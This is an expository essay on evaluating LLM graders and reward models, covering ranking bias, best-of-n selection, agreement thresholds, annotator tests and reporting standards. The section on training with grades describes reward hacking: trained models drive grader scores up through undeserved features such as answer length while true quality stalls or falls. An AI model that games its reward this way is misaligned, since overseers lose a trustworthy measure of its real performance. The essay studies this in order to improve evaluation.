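A grader's own mistakes can bias it against better models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes an extreme case, in which a model grades other models' answers to yes/no questions by comparing them with its own. The other models get right everything the grader gets right, plus some more. The grader marks those extra correct answers wrong because they differ from its own, so it ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. If a grader of critiques confuses reporting a belief with endorsing it, as Opus 4 did with Aunt Dahlia, it will likewise mark down a model that has learned to avoid the confusion.

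A grader with high agreement can still rank models incorrectly. If it matches 90% of the true labels, it could rate one model 10 percentage points too high and another 10 points too low, so its ranking is certain to be right only for models that differ by more than 20 points. Real graders' errors are rarely this lopsided, but leading models often differ by only a few points, so much smaller errors could change their order.

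A grader that treats every model alike can also produce a wrong ranking. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that this consistency is enough to identify the correct ranking when there are two score levels, but not when there are three or more. For example, a grader might always turn a true score of 0 into 0, 0.5 into 0.8, and 1 into 0.9. One model writes only critiques worth 0.5. Another writes critiques worth 1 in 55% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its true average is higher, at 0.55. The grader gives them averages of 0.80 and about 0.50. It orders all the critiques correctly but ranks the models wrongly, because averages depend on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

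Adding a second grader helps only if it has different biases. In Han and Kim's study, requiring two graders from different companies to agree removed most of GPT-6 Luna's wrong conclusions, but left conclusions for only eight of the 23 pairs of models. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree removed no mistakes, because each had made only one and it was the same one. On pairs of answers where the three cheaper graders all expressed a preference, all three contradicted the human vote 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements with the vote had been independent, the rate would have been 3.5%. Unusual votes may explain much of this difference, because sensible graders will all disagree with an eccentric vote.

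The problem is worst when developers have used the grader to build the systems it ranks. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that a leaderboard based on that grader measures how closely each system agrees with it. The paper compares this to defining the relevant documents as one search engine's top 20 results, which would give that search engine a perfect score.

### Picking the best argument

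Best-of-*n* selection keeps only the candidate that the grader ranks highest out of *n*. A perfectly accurate grader is always optimal for this, but the more accurate of two imperfect graders can be far worse at it.

Suppose one critique in fifty contains a polished mistake that makes it worthless. Grader 5 gives perfect scores to these critiques and no others, and orders the rest correctly. Grader 6 orders the better half of all critiques correctly and places them above the worse half, but orders the worse half at random. Grader 5's pairwise accuracy is about 0.96, and Grader 6's is about 0.88.

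Grader 5 picks a worthless critique 18% of the time with ten candidates and 87% of the time with 100, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one of the critiques it overrates. Grader 6 picks the best of ten unless all ten come from the worse half, which happens about once in a thousand. The weighted pairwise ranking error would penalise Grader 5 for the wide gaps it reverses, but it doesn't depend on how many candidates the grader will choose from.

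Ordinary random errors cause a milder version of the problem. Take the unbiased grader from the two-model example, with its correlation of about 0.55 within each model, and assume that quality and errors are normally distributed:

| Candidates | True gain over an average critique | Gain with a perfect grader | Amount by which the grader overrates its pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
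| 100 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Selecting critiques by the grader's score still helps, but about 70% of the selected critique's apparent advantage is error (in general, the share is 1 − *r*²). That critique's score is therefore poor evidence that it is good.

The largest test of whether accuracy predicts best-of-*n* results found a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' average scores on the two. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) had 113 reward models identify the one correct answer among four or, in one part, separate several correct answers from incorrect ones. Each model then chose among 16 new answers to questions in mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other areas. The correlation was probably high partly because the benchmark resembles best-of-*n* selection more than a test on pairs does, and partly because most of the best-of-*n* questions had checkable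 answers.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether graders follow individual users' preferences, found a much weaker link. Spearman's rho between its ranking of reward models and their best-of-*n* ranking was 0.26, though this was higher than for the two rival benchmarks. The published values are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the study compared only six reward models. If so, a random ranking would score at least 0.26 about a third of the time.

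Choosing the best answer from a larger pool exposes more of a grader's errors. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each picked the best of up to 405 answers, and a separate "gold" reward model graded the picks in place of people. The standard reward model scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but its picks received the lowest scores from the gold model.

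### Training on the grades

Training puts more pressure on a grader than selection does. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If some kind of answer earns undeserved high scores, training will make it more common, even if no one was looking for it.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), citing work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, reports that when a model is trained against a grader, the grader's scores typically keep rising while true quality levels off and may then fall. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores rose during training mainly because the answers got longer. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

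A grader's accuracy on a benchmark has been an unreliable guide to how well models trained with it perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among the top models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. In *R-Align* (2026), two graders with similar accuracy on three benchmarks were each used to train a model. Both models earned steadily higher grades, but on independent tests one kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

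Malik and colleagues trained models with 17 different reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a comparable model trained directly on the preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 all gave results near 60.3. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they would not show a later collapse. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to help at all, because their developers had built them from a different base model than the one being trained.

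A benchmark closer to the task can better predict how useful a reward model will be for training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained models with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variance in the trained models' results, while their accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%.

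Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one explanation for why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on order, but training also needs the grades to differ. If a grader gives nearly the same score to every answer that the model is likely to write, the procedure has almost nothing to reinforce. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the grades of two answers drawn from the model:

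$$\text{Var}(g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g(y)-g(y'))^2\big].$$

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}(g)^{-1/3}$, however accurate the grader is. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten.

The test used a model with 2.8 billion parameters, with another reward model standing in for human judgment. Five graders were trained on different mixtures of that model's own answers and answers from other sources. A sixth was built to rank all the answers perfectly but give them scores that were close together. The table shows four of the six, with all scores adjusted to a common scale.

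| Grader | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own answers | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Trained half and half | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Trained only on other answers | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After one pass through the training data, the perfect grader produced a significantly smaller true improvement than less accurate graders. Across the six graders, true improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, but at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other answers. The negative correlations are due in large part to the artificial perfect grader, and Razin and colleagues say that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation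 with improvement, at 0.94. With longer training, the less accurate graders stopped helping sooner and could even make the model worse.

A grader that gives every competent critique between 0.85 and 0.90 may rank them well enough to pick the best one but still work poorly as a training reward, because the scores vary so little. Reward variance also depends on who wrote the critiques, so a grader that clearly separates expert critiques may barely separate a small model's. Validation for training should therefore use critiques by the model to be trained, and researchers should score new ones by hand as training proceeds.

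### Correcting an average with a small human sample

When researchers need only an average, such as the mean quality of one model's critiques, they can correct a biased grader instead of replacing it. The method, prediction-powered inference, uses a grader's scores for many arguments and human scores for a small random sample. If the grader scores *N* arguments and people and the grader both score another *n*, the estimate is

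$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-g_j).$$

The second term estimates the grader's bias and removes it. Suppose a grader gives 10,000 critiques an average score of 0.62. On another 100 that experts also score, the grader averages 0.60 and the experts average 0.41, so the grader's scores are 0.19 too high on average. The corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.19 = 0.43.

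If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 and correlate at 0.7, this estimate has a standard error of 0.023. The experts' 100 scores alone would give an estimate of 0.41 with a standard error of 0.030. The grader's raw average has a standard error of 0.003, but it is biased.

If the human and grader scores have equal standard deviations and a correlation below 0.5, the differences $h_j-g_j$ vary more than the human scores, so the plain human average is more precise than the corrected estimate. The researchers can avoid this loss of precision by taking a weighted average of the two. The best weight on the corrected estimate here is 0.69, which gives 0.42 with a standard error of about 0.022. With the grader's help, the 100 expert scores give about the same precision as 194 expert scores would alone.

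However many arguments the grader scores, the saving cannot exceed a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}.$$

| Correlation between grader and human scores | Most that one human score can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 |

Linear correlation is the right measure for this use, because the human sample corrects the grader's general level and spread. Noise in the human scores still reduces the benefit. If it limits *r* to 0.85, as Cooper and colleagues estimate for their whole collection, even a perfect grader makes each expert score worth at most 3.6 scores without the grader. The relevant *r* is also the one for the evaluated model's own critiques, which is often lower than for a varied collection.

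For right-or-wrong scores, Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method that treats the scores as given can beat this limit. They also showed that the factor is at most 2 when the grader's agreement with the true labels is no higher than the evaluated model's own success rate. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten right ones. The grader agrees with the true labels 90% of the time, but half of its rejections are mistakes, *r*² is 0.44, and each human label is worth only 1.8 labels used without the grader.

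In their experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, the factor nearly always stayed below 2. With right-or-wrong grades, the exception was a leading model grading a much weaker one. The theoretical limit also rises if grading is easier than answering. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could make each human label worth up to 4. Spotting the flaw in a critique may well be easier than writing a good critique, but nobody has shown by how much. In Drucker and Mahowald's check of 60 counterexamples, Opus's verdicts correlated at 0.51 with the human majority's, which would make each majority verdict worth about 1.4.

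Researchers have to repeat the correction for every model they compare, because a grader's bias can differ from one model to another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the grader's rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting answers into the estimate. An extended version lets these rates vary between kinds of answer.

The human-graded sample must also be random. Critiques that researchers picked because graders disagreed about them, like many in Cooper and colleagues' collection, would give a misleading estimate of the grader's bias on ordinary critiques. The correction applies only to the average score, so a worthless critique that the grader scored 0.9 keeps that score.

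## Rules for accepting a grader and what published validations report

After measuring a grader's agreement with people, researchers still have to decide whether it is high enough. Some compare it with a fixed threshold, and others with the agreement another human rater would reach. Noisy human scores make a fixed threshold harder to meet but lower the accuracy a grader needs to match another human.

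### Labels and thresholds for kappa and alpha

The statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published the usual labels for kappa in 1977. Han and colleagues list them as "slight" for values up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80, and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing an example.

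The labels don't account for how common each score is. The same 90% raw agreement can count as "substantial" when weak and strong arguments are equally common, but only "moderate" when nine in ten arguments are weak. The labels also don't show which kind of mistake a grader makes. Claude Opus 4.5's agreement on counterexamples was "moderate", but it was more lenient than the human majority in every case where they disagreed.

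Klaus Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. He was writing about people who classify the same material and should be interchangeable, so a low alpha points to poor instructions or training. Haldar and Hockenmaier also apply the 0.80 threshold to model graders.

Experts agree too little about everyday arguments for any grader to meet a required alpha of 0.80. The three experts who scored debate-website arguments for Wachsmuth and colleagues had an alpha of 0.51 for overall quality. If that is the reliability of one expert's scores, even a perfect grader would have a correlation of at most 0.71 with them. An alpha below 0.80 is therefore not evidence against a grader unless the human raters agree more closely with each other.

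### Thresholds from essay scoring

Testing companies faced the same decision when they began to let programs score exam essays. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out guidelines for high-stakes tests, with these thresholds:

| Check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa between program and human | At least 0.70 |
| Correlation between program and human | At least 0.70 |
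| Loss against human–human agreement, on either measure | At most 0.10 |
| Standardised mean difference, all essays | At most 0.15 |
| Standardised mean difference, each subgroup of test takers | At most 0.10 |

The figure of 0.70 has a simple rationale, since two sets of scores with that correlation share about half of their variance. The standardised mean difference expresses a grader's generosity in standard deviations:

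$$d = \frac{\bar g-\bar h}{\sqrt{(s_g^2+s_h^2)/2}}.$$

Grader 1, which scored every critique too high but in the right order, has a *d* of 1.9. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, the limit of 0.15 allows an average difference of only 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1.

According to Casabianca and colleagues, testing programmes often decide whether to use a scoring model by checking such statistics against thresholds. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, for instance, lists exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa among its metrics. But agreement is only one of five kinds of evidence in the framework of Williamson and colleagues, so a researcher who adopts only the thresholds leaves out most of the framework. The other four concern whether the scoring model suits the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether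 they generalize across tasks and test forms, and how they affect different groups.

For arguments, the subgroups could be the people or models that wrote them, since biases for and against particular authors can cancel out in the overall difference. The check needs a lot of data, though. If both sets of scores have equal spreads and correlate at 0.7, an unbiased grader would exceed the limit of 0.10 about 36% of the time with 50 critiques in a subgroup. Reducing that to 5% takes roughly 230 critiques per subgroup.

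Rater noise has opposite effects on how hard the fixed thresholds and the permitted loss are to meet. The table uses the attenuation formula to show how strongly a grader must correlate with the true scores to meet each condition.

| Reliability of a single rater | Correlation of at least 0.70 | At most 0.10 below human–human correlation | Equal to human–human correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Impossible | 0.30 | 0.50 |
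| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

When the raters are noisy, the two conditions together reject nearly every grader, including good ones. But they also keep a poor grader from passing just because the human raters were worse. Rules that only compare the grader with humans can let such a grader pass.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a grader can replace a human rater. The test needs at least three raters and, they estimate, 50 to 100 items.

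1. Leave out one rater. For each item, measure how far the grader's score and the left-out rater's score are from the scores of the remaining raters.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the grader is at least as close as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the grader. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a tolerance ε from the rater's share, because human ratings cost more. Use a paired *t*-test to check whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the result.
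4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Accept the grader if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Four experts scored the critique about being unfree to walk at 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Suppose a grader gives it 0.50. If we leave out the expert who gave 0.35, that expert's typical distance (root mean squared difference) from the other three is 0.38 and the grader's is 0.23, so the grader is closer. The grader is also closer when we leave out the expert who gave 0.78. When we leave out either expert who gave 0.70, the grader is slightly farther from the other three than that expert is, at 0.22 compared with 0.21.

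Calderon and colleagues set the tolerance ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A tolerance of 0.2 is generous when there are thousands of critiques, because a grader could pass even if the expert were closer on 54% of them, the grader on 36%, and the two tied on the rest. The test is strict when there are few critiques. A grader that is closer exactly as often as each expert, with 10% ties, would barely pass with 100 critiques and would fail with 50.

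The test also rewards scores near the middle of the human ones, whether or not they distinguish good items from bad. On the SummEval news summaries, a small Mistral model's scores had a correlation of 0.12 with the human scores, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Yet the Mistral model's scores were at least as close to the human scores as a randomly chosen expert's 62% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced scores, which favour a grader that usually gives the most common score.

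Matching the human score distribution can greatly increase a grader's share of wins. Adding four rated examples to GPT-4o-mini's prompt raised its average share of wins on SummEval from 0 to 0.77, but raised its correlation only from 0.49 to 0.60. The test measures how close a grader's scores are to human scores, not whether it ranks arguments in the same order, so passing it doesn't show that a grader can identify the best argument.

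Weak raters are easier for a grader to beat, and Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately recruit them to justify a poor grader. But when the remaining raters disagree, each comparison is noisier, so the grader is less likely to win by a significant margin. In Calderon and colleagues' simulations, high disagreement usually made the test harder to pass. They recommend always reporting the raters' agreement and, if it is low, using an ε below 0.1 and more items.

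### Replacing one member of a panel

The alternative annotator test requires the same raters throughout, but in many collections different people rate different items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. They repeatedly resample the items, draw three human ratings for each, and replace one of the three with the grader's. They then compare Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel, $\alpha_m$, with alpha for the human panel, $\alpha_h$. The grader passes if

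$$\alpha_m + 0.1\,(1-\alpha_h) > \alpha_h$$

in at least about 95% of the resamples. In other words, the grader may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's may fall to 0.56.

The tolerance grows as the humans agree less, so a grader that answers at random can pass if human agreement is low enough. Two of the three pairs of ratings in a mixed panel include the grader. If the grader answers at random, those pairs agree only by chance, so $\alpha_m$ is about a third of $\alpha_h$, and the inequality holds whenever $\alpha_h$ is below about 0.13. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that a random grader began to pass when $\alpha_h$ fell below 0.1, and they recommend the test only when $\alpha_h$ is at least 0.2.

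The test was also checked on image labels with known answers. It accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human raters, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. This is good evidence that the test works where the human majority is usually right. The test can't detect mistakes that the grader shares with the humans.

Across 20 datasets, graders passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Results depended heavily on the task. On a persuasion dataset, where the human alpha was 0.31, every grader failed. The best mixed panels reached an alpha of 0.18, and the panel with Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 0.06, which implies that this model's agreement with the raters was around zero or lower. On a conversational safety dataset, four graders passed with their best prompts when the researchers pooled all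 raters, but only one of them also passed within each of 13 demographic groups.

### Standard deviations from the human average

Han and colleagues use differences between human raters as their yardstick. A grader must first reach a correlation of 0.80 with the average of three experts. The researchers then average its kappa with each expert and calculate

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{grader}}-\mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}},$$

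where the mean and standard deviation come from the kappas of the three pairs of experts. They call a grader human-like if *z* is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is higher. On 1,994 answers with known correct answers, the experts' mean kappa was 0.801. Of 54 graders, 23 were human-like and four super-consistent.

Three overlapping pairs are far too few to estimate a standard deviation, and one weak rater can make the rule much easier to pass. Suppose two experts agree at a kappa of 0.80, but each agrees with a third rater at only 0.65. The mean is then 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.07, so a grader with a kappa of 0.64 counts as human-like. If all three pairs had a kappa near 0.80, the same grader would fail by a wide margin.

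The published results also don't fit the stated rule. GPT-4.1 has a kappa of 0.792, below the human mean of 0.801, so its *z* should be negative, but it is 0.41. The published values imply a human mean of about 0.78. Han and colleagues say the mean varies with the model in the group, but their formula uses only human pairs, so the model could not affect it. With a mean of 0.801, at least four of the 27 accepted graders would fail. The limit of 1 is also a choice, and a limit of 0.5 would accept 18 graders while one of 1.96 would accept 33.

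Han and colleagues suggest that super-consistent graders may be either more reliable or too simplistic. But an accurate grader can be expected to agree with humans more than humans agree with each other, so a high *z* alone is no reason for suspicion.

### Comparison with non-experts

A grader may also replace cheaper human labour. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared GPT-4.1 with people without special expertise, using expert scores as the reference. Three administrative assistants scored 47 argumentative school essays, and three research assistants scored 48 answers about advanced biology. The report measured mean absolute error as a percentage of the scale.

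In the main analysis, GPT-4.1's error was lower than the non-experts' by 3 percentage points on the essays, which was statistically significant, and by 1.5 points on biology, which was not. The essay scale runs from 1 to 6, so 3 percentage points is 0.15 of a grade.

The 1.5-point difference in biology is hard to interpret. Without controls for who did the grading, the difference was 5.3 points and significant. But each grader is either a person or the model, so a regression with a separate term for each grader cannot estimate the average difference between people and the model. The 1.5 points probably compare GPT-4.1 with one of the three assistants, whose error was 13.7%, while the average for all three was 18.7%.

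Dev and colleagues describe the human comparison as a small pilot. It has no constant-score baseline, and its result supports replacing only non-expert raters. That may be too low a standard for philosophical critiques, because an untrained rater could easily make the same mistake about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs as Claude Opus 4 did.

### What published validations report

Many studies don't report enough to apply any of these rules. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a 2021 survey of 135 papers on text generation, only 18% of which included an analysis of agreement between raters.

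In medicine, where mistakes can be costly, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Its comparison of grader–expert agreement draws on a small part of them:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

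The median kappa is higher than the median correlation, but the difference can't be attributed to the measures because the rows cover different studies and tasks. The review sensibly avoids combining the results into one estimate. It also reports that some papers describe their rubrics, prompts, validation samples or human references incompletely.

A grader's agreement rate can depend heavily on the choice of reference. In one result from the review, a grader agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Agreement with at least one expert is a very weak requirement, because with two possible labels a grader meets it whenever the experts disagree with each other. If three experts chose between two labels at random, any grader would match at least one of them 87.5% of the time and the majority 50% of the time.

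A grader's agreement with experts can drop sharply when the material changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with experts when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts.

Haldar and Hockenmaier reanalyzed 761 MT-Bench comparisons between chatbot answers, each with at least two human verdicts. Their results give two very different impressions of the same human judgments.

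| Compared with the human raters | Accuracy | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.827 | 0.478 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.719 | 0.426 |
| GPT-4 | 0.671 | 0.396 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.668 | 0.385 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.556 | 0.239 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier attribute the gap between an accuracy of 0.827 and an alpha of 0.478 to chance agreement, but that can explain only part of it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement would be 0.33, and an accuracy of 0.827 would become a kappa of 0.74. The rest of the gap probably arises because accuracy is measured against the majority vote, which apparently includes the rater's own vote. In the part of MT-Bench that Calderon and colleagues used, pairs of human raters agreed on 66% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.49, which is close to the alpha of 0.478.

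Including people's own votes also makes the graders look worse by comparison. Qwen3-32B trails the humans by 11 percentage points on accuracy but by only 0.05 on alpha, and neither meets the 0.80 threshold.

Some of the graders' shortfall comes from their inconsistency. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons. The human raters did not judge any pair twice, so their consistency is unknown. Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend collecting repeated human ratings for this reason.

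### What a validation report has to state

Calderon and colleagues ask researchers who use their test to describe the raters' expertise, training and instructions, and to report how well the raters agreed. They should also justify the tolerance and the number of items, and give results for every grader they compared, including those they did not choose. For graders of arguments, a reader needs somewhat more:

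| Information | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Formula for the measure, including weights, ties and unusable answers | Whether other studies' figures are comparable |
| Results within positions as well as over the whole collection | Whether the grader distinguishes critiques or only positions |
| Number and expertise of raters per argument, and how their scores were combined | Whose judgment the grader matches |
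| Whether raters saw the grader's output, and whether a rater's own scores are in the reference | Whether the comparison favours the grader or the humans |
| Reliability of the human scores on the same arguments | How close the result is to the ceiling |
| Source and selection of the arguments, and the spread of their scores | Whether the test was unusually easy or hard |
| Results for a constant score, a length-only rule and a left-out human | Whether the grader did better than a program that cannot read, and than a person |
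| Interval from resampling positions | How much the result might change with new positions |
| Model version, full prompt, settings and number of runs | Whether the result applies to the grader in use |
| Choices made on the test data, such as prompts or thresholds | Whether the figure is likely to be too high |

The grader's prompt belongs in the validation report because changing it can change whether the grader passes. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed Omar and colleagues' test on 80% of datasets when its prompt included rated examples, but on 60% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead. Publishing the individual human ratings and the grader's scores lets readers calculate any measure the report omits.

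Suppose a report states that two experts independently scored 400 critiques of 120 positions, and that one expert's reliability within positions is 0.50. The grader's within-position correlation with the experts' average is 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.69. Because the report gives the reliability as well as the correlation, a reader can work out that the ceiling on this correlation is 0.82 and that the grader's correlation with the true scores is about 0.76, compared with 0.71 for a single expert. If the reliability is treated as exact, the 95% interval for the grader's corrected correlation runs from 0.66 to 0.85, so the grader may be slightly more or less accurate than one expert.
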